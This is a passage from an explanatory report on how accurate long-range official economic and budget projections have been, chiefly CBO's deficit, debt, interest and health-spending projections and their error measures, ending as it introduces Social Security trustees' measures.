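# How Accurate Long-Range Official Economic Projections Have Been, and What Their Record Implies for Forecasts of AI's Economic Effects

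## What long-range official projections are and how their errors are measured

Governments and international bodies publish long-range official projections of how an economy and its public finances would develop over the next ten to seventy-five years under stated assumptions. These projections usually cover output, employment, interest rates, public spending, tax revenue and government debt. Legislatures use them to judge whether current taxes can pay for promised spending and to estimate what new laws would cost. Some are now old enough to compare with what happened, and that record is the main evidence on how far to trust newer projections, including those that build in effects of artificial intelligence (AI).

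### Who makes them, and how far ahead they look

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a non-partisan agency of Congress, publishes a ten-year baseline, the central projection against which lawmakers compare policies. In its February outlook, CBO (2026) projected that federal debt would rise from 101% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2026 to 120% in 2036. The agency also extends the baseline to thirty years and projects that debt will reach 175% of GDP in 2056, according to *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO’s Long-Term Outlook*, an analysis by the budget-watchdog group CRFB.

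Aaron (2014), in *The Economics and Politics of Long-Term Budget Projections*, distinguishes two uses of these projections. One is to judge whether debt is heading for trouble, which requires the projected level to be about right. The other is to estimate the cost of a policy change, such as a tax cut. This depends only on the difference between projections with and without the change, so errors common to both largely cancel.

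The trustees of Social Security, the US public pension programme, project 75 years ahead. Their *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) covers 2026 to 2100 and presents "intermediate" assumptions, which they describe as their best estimate, alongside low-cost and high-cost alternatives. The retirement and survivors' part of the programme would cost 11.76% of taxable payroll in 2100 under the low-cost assumptions and 29.85% under the high-cost ones. Aaron defends the long horizon because pensions depend on 35 years of earnings and Congress phases in changes slowly. Congress enacted a benefit cut in 1983 that began only in 2000 and did not apply in full to new retirees until 2022. Aaron would shorten the horizon for Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, from 75 years to 25 because its costs depend on medical technology that nobody can foresee.

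Britain's official fiscal watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), publishes 50-year projections every two years. In its 2026 baseline, public debt rises from 94% to 300% of GDP, compared with 274% in the 2024 version, according to *Chart of the week* (2026) by ICAEW, a British accountancy body. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) projects only about five years ahead in its *World Economic Outlook*, but it covers nearly every country, which makes its record useful for comparisons.

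### Projections, forecasts and later laws

A projection is an estimate of what would happen under stated assumptions, usually that current law stays in place, whereas a forecast is what its author expects to happen, including any policy changes. Aaron considers projections practical because people who disagree about what Congress will do can still work from the same one, even if they find it implausible.

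Current law can include scheduled changes. For example, Congress capped the deduction for state and local taxes at $40,000 for 2025 but at $10,000 after 2029 (Betz 2025, *CBO's Economic Forecast*). CBO includes the drop in its projections, whether or not anyone expects Congress to let it happen. People can also disagree about how to apply the current-law rule. Aaron objected that CBO's long-range figures assumed Social Security and Medicare's hospital insurance would pay full benefits after their reserves ran out, which the law forbids. He estimated that correcting this would have nearly eliminated the primary deficit (the deficit before interest payments) in CBO's 2014 long-term baseline.

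Agencies supply their own best estimates of growth, interest rates and birth rates, so a typical official projection combines a forecast of the economy with a fixed assumption about the law. Only the forecast can be wrong in the ordinary sense. *2026 Fiscal risks and sustainability report* (Josephs and Miles, 2026) presented the OBR's 50-year figures as "not forecasts", and the OBR thought it "almost certain" that future governments would act, according to AJ Bell's *UK debt will grow "explosively" if not addressed by governments*. The projection has therefore not failed if British debt never reaches 300% of GDP because a government raises taxes.

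An audit must therefore remove the effect of later legislation before scoring a projection. Suppose an agency projects a deficit of 3% of GDP, the legislature then cuts taxes by 1% of GDP, and the deficit turns out to be 4.2%. The raw error is 1.2 percentage points, but only the 0.2 points not explained by the tax cut are evidence about the agency's methods. In its review of the 2025 budget, CBO (2026) makes this correction by adding the estimated cost of each later law to the old baseline, plus interest on any extra borrowing. It uses the cost estimates that its analysts and those of Congress's tax committee made around the time of enactment, so any errors in those estimates remain in the score.

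CBO counts most surprises from the executive branch as projection error because it often cannot separate the effects of administrative decisions from everything else. In January 2025 it projected $76 billion of customs duties for the fiscal year, based on the tariffs then in force. The new administration raised tariffs, and the government collected $195 billion. Counting that gap as error changes the direction of the overall result, since CBO overestimated the 2025 deficit by $101 billion with customs duties included but underestimated it by $13 billion without them.

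Excluding the effects of new legislation from measured errors makes them a fairer test of the forecaster but a worse guide to the future, because actual debt in 2056, for example, will reflect both forecasting errors and new laws. Differing policy assumptions also complicate comparisons between forecasters. As CBO (2017) explained, the White House assumes that Congress will adopt the president's budget, while private forecasters guess at future policy. Early in 2009, many private forecasters expected a stimulus law that CBO had to leave out, and Congress passed one weeks later.

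### From growth to debt

Over long horizons CBO projects potential output, the highest output an economy can sustain without rising inflation. Betz lists the main ingredients: the potential labour force, the services that the capital stock of buildings, machines and software provides, and total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. A standard growth-accounting equation combines them:

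growth of output = growth of total factor productivity + *a* × growth of capital + (1 − *a*) × growth of labour

Here *a* is capital's share of national income, roughly a third. In an invented but plausible example, total factor productivity grows by 1.0% a year, capital by 2.4% and labour by 0.3%. Output then grows by 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 2.0% a year, and labour productivity, or output per unit of labour, grows by 1.7%. If total factor productivity grows by only 0.5%, output growth falls to 1.5%. It falls somewhat further over time because businesses invest less when the economy grows more slowly.

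Total factor productivity is harder to project than the number of workers, because demographers can already count most of the next twenty years' workers. Even past productivity can't be observed directly and is estimated as the part of output that measurable inputs don't explain. Betz reports that CBO projects long-run productivity growth from a weighted average of the past 25 years, then adds the effects of policies or economic changes that depart significantly from that experience. CBO now includes AI in its projections, and in its 2026 outlook it expects wider use of generative AI to speed up productivity growth.

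The growth rate then feeds into the debt ratio, government debt as a percentage of GDP. Write *d* for this year's ratio, *i* for the average interest rate on the debt, *g* for the growth rate of GDP in money terms (real growth plus inflation) and *p* for next year's primary deficit as a percentage of GDP. Leaving aside asset sales and similar items:

next year's debt ratio = *d* × (1 + *i*) / (1 + *g*) + *p*

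Interest increases the debt, while growth increases the GDP it is measured against. If debt is 100% of GDP, the interest rate is 3.5%, GDP grows 4% a year and the primary deficit is 2% of GDP, next year's debt ratio is 100 × 1.035/1.04 + 2, or about 101.5%. After thirty years it is about 143%. If growth is 3.5% instead, the ratio after thirty years is 160%, with no change in policy.

CBO's 2026 baseline shows the same mechanism. The primary deficit shrinks from 2.6% of GDP in 2026 to 2.1% in 2036, yet the total deficit grows from 5.8% to 6.7% because interest costs rise. Brookings' *An update on the federal budget outlook* singles out interest rates as the assumption to which long-term projections are particularly sensitive. Assumptions about spending and taxes compound too. Aaron recalls six projections that CBO published in 2005, which combined three spending paths with two revenue paths.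 Their results for 2050 ranged from federal debt of 449% of GDP to net federal assets of 124% of GDP.

### Four ways to score a projection

In this report, an error is the projected value minus the actual value, so a positive error is an overestimate. For example, in January 2017 CBO projected that growth would average 2.2% over 2017 and 2018. Actual growth averaged 2.6%, so the error was −0.4 percentage points (CBO 2023). Some academic studies subtract the projected value from the actual value instead, which reverses the signs.

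The table shows how five invented projections of average growth scored. The forecaster gave each projection a range of one percentage point above and below it, intended to contain the actual outcome two-thirds of the time.

| Projection | Projected growth (%) | Actual growth (%) | Error (points) | Error without sign | Error squared | Outcome inside range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | yes |
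| B | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | yes |
| C | 3.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 | 2.0 | 4.00 | no |
| D | 2.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | yes |
| E | 2.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | yes |

The average error is the mean of the errors, 3.0/5 = 0.6 points. Overestimates and underestimates cancel, so it measures bias, a tendency to err in one direction, and can be zero even for a forecaster who is always badly wrong. The average absolute error ignores the signs and is 4.0/5 = 0.8 points. The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared error, √(5.0/5) = 1.0 points. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so projection C accounts for half of the total absolute error but four-fifths of the total squared error.

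The root mean square error combines bias and scatter. Its square equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors (here 0.36 + 0.64 = 1). CBO uses the root mean square error of its past forecasts to put ranges around new ones, unless the average error is at least three-tenths of the root mean square error. In that case it uses the "two-thirds spread", the distance between the highest and lowest errors that remain after it drops the top sixth and the bottom sixth. The invented forecaster's average error is six-tenths of its root mean square error, twice that threshold.

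Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the published ranges, here four out of five, or 80%. The forecaster aimed for 67%, but five cases are far too few to show that the ranges are too wide. With real data, ranges can be too wide to be of much help. In *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, Müller and Watson (2016) imagined a statistician in 1946 who used the turbulent years since 1901 to predict average US growth per person from 1947 to 1992. The resulting 67% range ran from 0.1% to 3.7% a year, and the outcome was 2.1%. Ranges based on past errors also have a more basic limit because, as Aaron argues, wars, pandemics and medical advances have no well-defined probabilities.

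CBO states revenue errors as a percentage of actual revenue but deficit errors as a percentage of GDP, because when the budget is nearly balanced, even a small error would be an enormous percentage of the deficit.

### Why small errors grow and evidence thins

Growth averaged over several years can be easier to project than growth over one or two, since booms and recessions partly offset each other. CBO finds its five-year growth forecasts no less accurate than its two-year ones. But debt and living standards depend on the level of output, which accumulates every year's growth error. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 2.0% a year and the other by 1.5%, the first will be 5% larger after ten years, 16% larger after thirty and 45% larger after seventy-five. Errors in projected debt also accumulate, as CBO noted in a 2019 audit, because each year's error in the deficit adds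 to the last.

The horizons at which errors matter most have the fewest completed tests. Before 1992, CBO's economic forecasts covered only six years. Its long-term budget projections began in 1996, so the earliest reach their thirtieth year in 2026. According to Aaron, Medicare's trustees moved to a 75-year horizon in 1983, so nobody can fully score that year's projection until 2058. Projection methods will have changed by then, and CBO warns that such changes make it hard to infer future errors from past ones.

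Annual publication yields fewer independent tests of accuracy than there are projections, because the periods they cover overlap. Ten-year projections made at the start of 2000 and of 2001 share nine of their ten years. If an agency makes one at the start of each year from 2000 to 2008, all nine cover the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. If all nine prove too high, the errors may reflect a single unexpected event.

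Even a century and a half of data contains few non-overlapping periods for testing long-range forecasts. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2021) fitted simple statistical models to the data up to successive past dates, then compared the predictions with average outcomes over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. For US growth over ten years, 72% of outcomes (65 of 90) fell inside one model's 68% ranges. A series from 1871 to 2020 yields 93 ten-year forecasts but only nine ten-year periods that do not overlap. It yields 78 forecasts over 25 years, with three such periods, and 53 over 50 years, with one. Lunsford and West therefore tested 68% ranges instead of 90% ones, because too few outcomes fall in the extremes to test the wider ranges. They also pooled data from many countries, though they concede that these samples are highly correlated.

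Müller and Watson tried another way around the shortage by predicting average stock returns over 130 trading days from the previous 260. This keeps the horizon long relative to the data and gives 178 separate tests. Their predicted ranges did well, which is good evidence for the statistical formulas but much weaker evidence about productivity over the next thirty years.

### Structural breaks

A structural break is a lasting change in the average or trend of a series, as opposed to a temporary swing. Two invented series of annual growth, in per cent, show the difference:

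| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural break | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Temporary dip | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At the end of year 7 the two series are identical, so no statistical test on these numbers could show which one applies. Even at the end of year 10, a forecaster who uses the average of the whole broken series will project 1.5%, which is half a percentage point too high. British forecasters made a similar error after 2008, when they kept expecting productivity growth to recover.

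Breaks can also make forecast ranges too narrow. Müller and Watson simulated series that resemble US labour productivity growth, with 65 years of data and a forecast horizon about half as long. Their standard 67% ranges contained 72% of outcomes when there were no breaks, but only 58% when breaks were frequent and large. A wider version, designed to withstand many kinds of slow-moving change, still contained 67%, but it gives a less precise forecast. For average US labour productivity growth over the 75 years after 2014, the standard range is 1.3% to 2.5% a year and the wider one is 0.6% to 2.8%. After 75 years of compounding, output per hour would be nearly two and a half times as high at the top of the standard range as at the bottom, and about five times as high for the wider range.

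## US federal budget projections: the record at five, ten and thirty years

CBO regularly compares its old baselines with actual outcomes, and these comparisons are the main evidence on how accurate US budget projections have been up to ten years ahead. They cover the projections CBO has made each spring since 1984. CBO calls the fiscal year that begins about six months after a spring projection the "budget year". It counts the year already under way as the first, so the "sixth year" is about five years ahead and the "eleventh year" about ten. Until 1995 CBO projected only five years beyond the current one, so its eleventh-year record starts with the spring 1996 projection. The published errors exclude the estimated effects of laws enacted after each projection.

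### Deficits and debt up to five years ahead

In its 2019 audit, CBO measured errors in projected deficits and debt as a percentage of GDP. Positive averages are overestimates.

| Projection | Average error | Average absolute error | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit, budget year | +0.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Deficit, sixth year | −0.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Debt, budget year | +0.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
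| Debt, sixth year | −0.6 | 7.1 | 8.8 |

CBO's average errors are close to zero, so it had no strong tendency to project deficits or debt too high or too low. Individual projections still missed by a lot. The typical error in the sixth-year deficit was 2% of GDP, or about $400 billion in the 2018 economy.

The typical error in sixth-year debt is more than three times as large because deficit errors accumulate. If they grow steadily from 1% of GDP one year ahead to 2% five years ahead, they add up to about 7.5% of GDP, close to the 7.1% that CBO found. Most of the deficit errors within a single projection were therefore probably in the same direction, since errors in opposite directions would have cancelled.

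The average error for the sixth-year deficit is also tiny because two larger errors offset each other. A summary on CBO's *Accuracy of Projections* page gives the average error in revenue projections as 1.2% for the budget year and 5.6% for the sixth year, both overestimates. Federal revenue is around 17% of GDP, so the sixth-year error equals about 1% of GDP and would by itself have made projected deficits too small. But CBO also overestimated spending, which pushed projected deficits the other way. The two errors tended to offset each other in the sixth-year projections for 2009 to 2018, but in those for 1989 to 2002 they compounded, and the deficit errors were larger. Relying on the small average therefore means assuming that the revenue and spending errors will keep offsetting each other.

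CBO's budget-year errors were largest for projections made near the start of a recession, mostly because it overestimated revenue. The White House's errors were similar in size and followed the same pattern, so the problem doesn't seem unique to CBO.

Later audits changed these results only slightly. CBO (2024) added projections made through 2023 and found that the agency had tended to overestimate both deficits and longer-term debt. The 2019 audit had shown an average underestimate of sixth-year debt, but it was only 0.6% of GDP, compared with a typical error of 7.1%, so a few more years of data could easily reverse the sign. CBO (2026) put the average absolute error for the budget-year deficit at 1.1% of GDP over 1985 to 2024, with overestimates in about two-thirds of years.

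Recent errors have varied widely around that average. CBO overestimated the 2022 deficit by 0.8% of GDP. It underestimated revenue by 10% and spending by 5%, and these errors partly offset each other. CBO projected a 2023 deficit of $1.0 trillion, and the actual deficit was twice that. The gap was 3.9% of GDP, more than three and a half times the usual error. Higher-than-projected spending accounted for about $0.6 trillion of the gap, and lower-than-projected revenue accounted for the rest. CBO underestimated the 2024 deficit by 1.1% of GDP.

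The 2025 deficit that CBO projected in June 2024 was too large by 0.7% of GDP, or 0.3% excluding customs duties. According to CBO, the companies in the S&P 500 were worth 30% more at the end of that fiscal year than when it prepared its forecast, which probably helped reduce the deficit by raising receipts from taxes on capital gains.

### Spending ten years ahead

The fullest evidence on ten-year projections comes from CBO's (2023) review of its own projections of federal spending for years up to 2021. The review covers 37 projections of total spending for the budget year, 33 for the sixth year and 16 for the eleventh. CBO overestimated total spending in about three-quarters of the projections for both the budget year and the sixth year. All 16 projections for the eleventh year were too high, over half of them by more than 10%.

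The next table gives the average error by category as a percentage of actual spending. "Mandatory" spending follows from standing rules about who qualifies for what, while Congress sets "discretionary" spending each year.

| Category | Share of spending, 1993–2021 (%) | Budget year | Sixth year | Eleventh year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security | 21.7 | +0.2 | +1.7 | +2.9 |
| Medicare | 12.3 | +2.0 | +7.0 | +14.2 |
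| Medicaid (health care for people on low incomes) | 7.3 | +2.4 | +10.0 | +16.9 |
| Other mandatory | 15.1 | +5.2 | −1.2 | −5.7 |
| Discretionary | 34.5 | +1.5 | +2.4 | +4.2 |
| Net interest | 9.1 | +6.5 | +56.5 | +106.4 |

Ten years ahead, CBO on average projected more than twice the interest that the government actually paid. Weighting each category's eleventh-year error by its share of spending gives an overestimate of about 14% for the whole budget. Interest contributes nearly 10 percentage points of that, although it is less than a tenth of spending, and the other categories together contribute about 4. The true contribution of interest was probably somewhat smaller, because its share of spending had fallen below average by the years these projections cover.

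Social Security spending was much easier to project. Few people join or leave the programme each year relative to the number already on it, and most of the error came from the annual cost-of-living increase, which follows consumer prices. In 2004, for example, CBO projected an increase of 2.2% for 2009, but the actual increase was 5.8%. In 2011 it projected 2.3% for 2021, and the actual increase was 1.3%. Errors like these go in both directions, so they partly cancel over time.

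After CBO adjusts its projections of discretionary spending for the amounts that Congress later approved, most of the remaining error comes from how fast agencies spend the money. CBO has tended to assume that they spend it faster than they do, which makes its projections too high. It often applies the same spending rate to every future year, so the error builds up. All of its eleventh-year projections of non-defence discretionary spending were too high.

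### The long fall in interest rates

Interest rates on US government debt fell, with interruptions, from the early 1980s until 2021. CBO repeatedly underestimated how far they would fall and for how long. In March 2011, it projected that the rate on ten-year Treasury notes would average 4.8% from 2011 to 2021, but the rate averaged 2.1%. Adjusted for later laws, that projection implied more than $940 billion of net interest in 2021, but the government paid about $350 billion.

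Over four decades, CBO usually overestimated interest rates. Its five-year forecasts of the ten-year Treasury rate, made from 1984 to 2017, were too high 31 times out of 34, by 0.9 percentage points on average. Its five-year forecasts of the three-month Treasury bill rate were too high 29 times out of 35, by 1.2 points on average. Even its two-year forecasts were too high 28 times out of 37 for the ten-year rate and 28 times out of 40 for the three-month rate.

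Other forecasters made the same mistake, so CBO could not have avoided it by copying them. Economists have since proposed explanations for the fall in rates, including slower growth, an ageing population, greater income inequality, and more saving in emerging economies. Some of these were visible at the time, but a forecaster would also have needed to know how strongly they would affect rates, and economists still disagree about that.

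CBO has published little evidence on how accurate its economic forecasts are beyond five years. The 2025 edition of its economic forecasting record compares CBO's forecasts with those of the White House and two surveys of private forecasters. It covers forecasts from as early as 1976 but scores only the first two and first five years of each. The eleventh-year errors in interest spending are therefore indirect, and discouraging, evidence about CBO's ten-year interest rate forecasts.

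The spending audit ends with fiscal 2021, just before the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply. The rise interrupted the run of overestimates at short horizons, but it did not start a lasting run of underestimates. CBO underestimated total spending by 9% for 2023 and by 6% for 2024, partly because interest rates rose faster than it had projected. In May 2024, with rates already high, CBO forecast that the three-month rate would average 4.8% in fiscal 2025. It averaged 4.2%, and the interest projection for that year was 5% too high.

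The effect on the ten-year record will take longer to appear. CBO's projections from the early 2010s assumed that interest rates would climb back towards earlier levels, so its ten-year projections for 2023 and later should have smaller errors than those for 2021. In 2025 the government paid $970 billion in net interest, slightly more than CBO had projected in 2011 for 2021. CBO was right that rates would rise, but they stayed low for a decade first.

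### How much evidence sixteen projections provide

Sixteen overestimates out of sixteen look like very strong evidence of bias, because the probability of that result would be 1 in 65,536 if the errors were independent and CBO was equally likely to err in either direction.

The sixteen projections overlap, so they are much closer to two independent tests than to sixteen. The first was made in 1996 for 2006 and the last in 2011 for 2021, and only two ten-year spans fit between 1996 and 2021 without overlapping. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, two overestimates in a row would happen one time in four. The overlapping projections do add some information, because CBO revised its methods and assumptions each year.

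Most of the error also came from interest rates, which fell below what almost everyone expected during the years all sixteen projections covered. If rates had risen unexpectedly instead, the same forecasters using the same methods might have underestimated interest costs all sixteen times. So although the record is good evidence that ten-year projections can be badly wrong, it is weak evidence that the next one will be too high.

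The case for a lasting bias is stronger for discretionary spending. The error there comes from assumptions about how quickly agencies spend money, and it recurs across hundreds of separate accounts in both booms and recessions. CBO could in principle correct it by lowering its assumed spending rates, but its overestimates of non-defence discretionary spending have grown over the past several years. CBO suggests that later funding decisions may have contributed to the increase in its overall discretionary error since 2006. Congress now approves full-year funding an average of 123 days into the fiscal year, compared with 65 days between 1993 and 2005, and the delays may change spending patterns in ways that are hard to anticipate.

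Consistent errors can also make a projection look more certain than it is. For total spending and for Medicare, the middle two-thirds of errors lie closer together at the eleventh year than at the sixth, but the eleventh-year projections are less accurate because their errors cluster around a large overestimate instead of around zero. In its charts, CBO usually applies the spread of past errors in total spending only to the current year and the next five. For its February 2023 baseline, the resulting range for 2028 spending was $0.9 trillion wide.

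### Slow recognition of changes in health spending

Growth in Medicare spending changed pace abruptly, while interest rates declined over decades, so Medicare shows more clearly how CBO copes with a structural break. Growth slowed significantly from 1996 to 2002, and CBO says it took several years to recognise that this was more than a short-term departure from the trend and to reflect it fully in its projections. The agency attributes the slowdown to changes in patients' demand for care and in how doctors and hospitals behaved. Growth picked up in the early 2000s, and CBO was again late to recognise the slowdown that followed around the recession of 2007 to 2009.

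Even competent forecasters might have reacted this late, because after two or three years of slow growth, a temporary dip and a lasting change look alike in the data. An agency that revised its long-run trend after every dip would have underestimated growth whenever it recovered, as Medicare's did after 2002. Waiting reduces the risk of that error, but it leaves the old trend in several years of projections. CBO overestimated Medicare spending in the eleventh year of its projections by an average of 14%.

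A forecaster can also recognise a break in a trend and still underestimate its size, as CBO did with Medicaid. In the early 1990s CBO expected the programme's rapid growth of the previous decade to continue. Growth slowed abruptly from 1994, partly because of new laws and partly because a strong economy reduced the number of people who qualified. CBO lowered its projections, but through the 2000s growth slowed more than it had allowed for. Its sixth-year and eleventh-year projections have consistently overestimated Medicaid spending for 2010 and later, partly because spending on long-term care grew more slowly than expected.

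The most recent errors are in the opposite direction. In June 2024 CBO underestimated Medicare spending for 2025 by 5% and Medicaid spending by 10%, because both programmes had more enrollees and higher costs per person than it expected. These errors cover only one year and may not persist.

The Tax Policy Center's *How accurate are long-run budget projections?* (updated in 2024) describes the same difficulty over longer periods. For decades, health costs per person grew faster than incomes, even after adjusting for ageing. This extra growth slowed abruptly in the 2000s, and nobody knows whether the slowdown will last. CBO's recent long-run projections assume that extra growth has resumed at less than its historical average. This is a reasonable hedge between the two trends, but it will be wrong if either continues.

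### Errors with and without new laws

All of these results depend on CBO's adjustment for later laws, which can reverse the direction of an error. In March 2020, just before Congress responded to the pandemic, CBO projected that the government would spend $4.8 trillion in 2021. Actual spending was $6.8 trillion, so the unadjusted projection was 29% too low. But Congress had since passed laws that CBO estimated would add $2.2 trillion to that year's spending. With that amount included, the projection was about $190 billion, or 3%, too high.

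The same reversal appears across the whole record. *The Debt Is Headed to Record Levels. That’s the Good News*, by the centrist political organisation No Labels, compares CBO's original debt projections this century with actual debt, without adjusting for legislation. The average gap is about 8% of GDP over the first five years and roughly 30% beyond that. For deficits, the gaps are about 3% and just over 5% of GDP. Almost all of these errors are underestimates, whereas CBO's own audit of 1984 to 2023 found that its longer-term debt projections tended to be too high. The two results cover different periods, but both can be correct, because Congress passed laws that added heavily to the debt, while falling interest rates and slower health spending made existing laws cheaper than CBO had projected.

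Laws passed after a projection is made usually account for more of its error than CBO's own forecasting does. In the sixth year, this was true of both mandatory and discretionary spending, but errors in projecting interest were nearly three times as large as the effect of legislation.

Removing the effect of new laws can also make projections look more accurate than they were. When CBO fails to foresee a recession, the lost revenue counts as its error. The cost of a stimulus law that Congress passes in response does not, even though the recession caused both and both add to the debt.

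Recent revisions show how much the distinction matters, because large changes from different sources partly cancelled. The Peterson Foundation's *New Report*, a summary of CBO's February 2026 outlook, shows projected ten-year deficits $1.4 trillion higher than in the January 2025 projection. New laws added $3.4 trillion and changes to the economic forecast added $0.7 trillion, while technical changes, meaning everything else, subtracted $2.7 trillion.

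### Projections beyond ten years

CBO's budget projections beyond ten years have no accuracy audit like those for its shorter-term projections. Aaron traces the history of these longer projections from 1996 to 2014, and the early ones are now old enough to compare with actual outcomes.

In the long-term projections that CBO released before 2000, debt grew faster than the economy. It exceeded 100% of GDP by 2020 in all versions but one, which assumed that discretionary spending would rise only with prices and that deficits would not slow economic growth. Debt reached about 100% of GDP in 2020. The match is largely a coincidence, because the path of debt depended on events that CBO had not projected: budget surpluses around 2000, followed by tax cuts, two wars, a financial crisis and a pandemic.

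By 2000 the budget was in surplus, and four years of good budget news had turned a long-term projection of rising debt into one in which the government paid off all its debt. It would do so before 2010 if the surpluses persisted, or by 2020 if the budget outside Social Security was merely balanced. No version of the projections showed debt returning to its 2000 share of GDP within two decades, but it did so within a few years.

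In the six projections from 2005, which followed a similar set in 2003, debt in 2010 ranged from 40.5% to 43.5% of GDP. The table shows how far they diverged after 2010. Debt is shown as a percentage of GDP, and negative numbers indicate net assets.

| Spending path | 2030, low revenue | 2030, high revenue | 2050, low revenue | 2050, high revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 138 | 91 | 449 | 286 |
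| Intermediate | 97 | 50 | 256 | 96 |
| Low | 39 | −10 | 34 | −124 |

The range for 2050 is so wide that almost any outcome would fall within it. The range for 2010 was only three percentage points wide, and actual debt was about 61% of GDP, far above all six figures. The six paths varied policy and health costs but included nothing like the 2008 financial crisis. A set of scenarios can therefore miss what happens within five years even when its range for 2050 is too wide to guide a decision. CBO now projects that debt in 2030 will exceed the post-war record of 106% of GDP, according to the Peterson Foundation. That projection lies between the two highest of the six paths.

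Aaron objects that sets like this gave readers no guidance on which path deserved most attention. From 2007 CBO published two paths instead. The extended baseline mostly followed current law. The "alternative fiscal scenario" assumed that Congress would keep renewing expiring tax cuts and change some other laws, as it had before. Many observers considered the alternative scenario more realistic.

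Aaron disagrees, because from 2011 the scenario assumed that revenue would settle at 18% of GDP after the first ten years whatever Congress did. A tax increase therefore had no effect on projected primary deficits after the tenth year, while a spending cut reduced them permanently. When Congress ended some of the early-2000s tax cuts for people with high incomes, the scenario's projected long-run primary deficit did not change. The revenue assumption, a technical convention, made spending cuts look like the only way to reduce long-run deficits.

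Health costs produced the largest documented revisions. Between 2007 and 2014, CBO lowered its projection of Medicare spending by $554 billion for 2030 and by $1.3 trillion for 2050, in 2014 dollars. Aaron calculates that without those revisions, the 2014 extended baseline would have shown a primary deficit of 3.6% of GDP instead of 1.4% in 2030, and 4.9% instead of 1.5% in 2050. Seven years of revisions had therefore removed more than two-thirds of the projected primary deficit for 2050. New laws explain part of the change, but most of it came from CBO assuming a smaller gap between the growth of health spending and the growth of incomes. CBO could not test that assumption, and economists have no generally accepted explanation for why the gap changes.

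Large revisions have continued since then:

- In 2023 CBO projected that debt would be 177% of GDP in 2052, compared with 185% a year earlier, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of CBO June 2023 Long Term Budget Outlook* (2023). A law that limited annual spending explained most of the change.
- In CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook* (2024), projected debt in 2053 was 17 percentage points of GDP lower than in the previous year's report. The same spending limits were again a key reason.
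- In March 2025 CBO projected debt of 156% of GDP in 2055, as reported in the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Releases March 2025 Long-Term Budget and Economic Outlook* (2025). Within a year it had raised the figure for 2055 to 172%. In 2026 CBO released only the data for its long-term outlook, without the usual report.

CBO's projection of federal debt in 2055 rose from 156% of GDP to 172% in one year, so at least one of the two projections must miss the actual figure by eight percentage points or more. The projections assume different laws, and each could be right about the laws it assumed, so the gap does not prove that CBO's methods are poor. It does show how quickly a thirty-year projection becomes outdated. The 16-point revision equals more than a quarter of the total rise in debt that CBO had projected for the three decades to 2055.

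### Whether very long projections are worth making

Aaron concludes from this history that longer projections can make decisions worse. Legislators may give distant years too much weight and have too little time to study all the figures, so a dramatic figure for 2080 can distract them from a more reliable one for 2035. The risk is especially high for deficits because they are small differences between two large totals, so modest errors in spending or revenue produce large errors in the deficit.

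Aaron's strongest evidence is Medicare, whose trustees publish their own 75-year projections. In 2000 they projected that the programme would cost 5.3% of GDP in 2075. The figure was 8.5% in the 2002 projection, 11.2% in 2007 and 6.7% in 2014. The first change came largely from an expert panel's recommendation to assume that health spending per person would grow one percentage point a year faster than income after the first 25 years. Aaron points out that doctors in 1940 could not have foreseen organ transplants or most of the drugs in use today.

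He is even more critical of projections with no end date. Those for Social Security and Medicare mostly assume that conditions stay as they are in the 75th year, so they contain no new information about later years, yet the totals keep growing. In one set of private estimates, the permanent gap between spending and revenue was nearly four times the gap up to 2040.

Penner argues in *The Reliability of Long-Term Budget Projections* that even wrong projections can be useful, because they can show where important parts of the budget, the economy and the population are heading. The ageing of the US population, for example, will strain the workforce and social programmes under a wide variety of models. Because bad luck is perhaps as likely as good luck, Penner advises governments to plan conservatively.

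Like Penner, Aaron defends 75-year projections for Social Security on the grounds that they depend mainly on demography, which changes slowly. The two disagree about what to do when the uncertainty is much greater. Aaron doubts that greater uncertainty always strengthens the case for acting early. He imagines two variables with the same range of possible outcomes, one based on good historical data and the other on little better than guesswork, and argues that precaution is easier to justify for the first.

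That argument needs a further premise, because if the probabilities are identical, standard decision theory recommends the same precaution in both cases. Any difference must come from something else, such as the chance that waiting will produce better information about the poorly understood variable. Aaron does note that acting now can raise the cost of later action or rule it out. Penner's advice is also incomplete, because equal chances of good and bad luck justify caution only if bad luck hurts more than good luck helps. That is plausible for government debt, because a government that has borrowed too much may have to cut spending suddenly in a crisis, while one that has borrowed too little can cut taxes later.

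The Tax Policy Center agrees with Penner, arguing that CBO's long-run projections have consistently indicated since the 1990s that debt will eventually grow faster than the economy unless policy changes. The projections of 2000 fit this account only in part. CBO was right even then to worry about an ageing population and rising health costs, but its projected path of debt put the problem decades later than it arrived. A government deciding whether to cut taxes this year needs to know the timing as well as the long-run direction.

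## Seventy-five-year projections of US Social Security: outside audits and the replies

The main argument for projecting Social Security 75 years ahead is that demographics change slowly. The programme's trustees have published projections of that length since 1965. The oldest runs to about 2040, but enough outcomes are known to judge how much slow demographic change has helped the projections' accuracy.

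### What the trustees project

Social Security gets most of its income from a 12.4% tax on earnings up to an annual limit. The trustees express most results as a percentage of taxable payroll, which is roughly the total of the earnings subject to that tax. The Social Security Trustees use these main measures:

- The income rate is a year's income, leaving out interest, as a percentage of taxable payroll.
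- The cost rate is a year's cost, mostly benefits, as a percentage of taxable payroll.
- The annual balance is the income rate minus the cost rate.
- The trust fund ratio is the programme's reserves at the start of a year as a percentage of that year's cost.
- The depletion date is when the reserves run out. After that, the programme can pay only what its current income covers.
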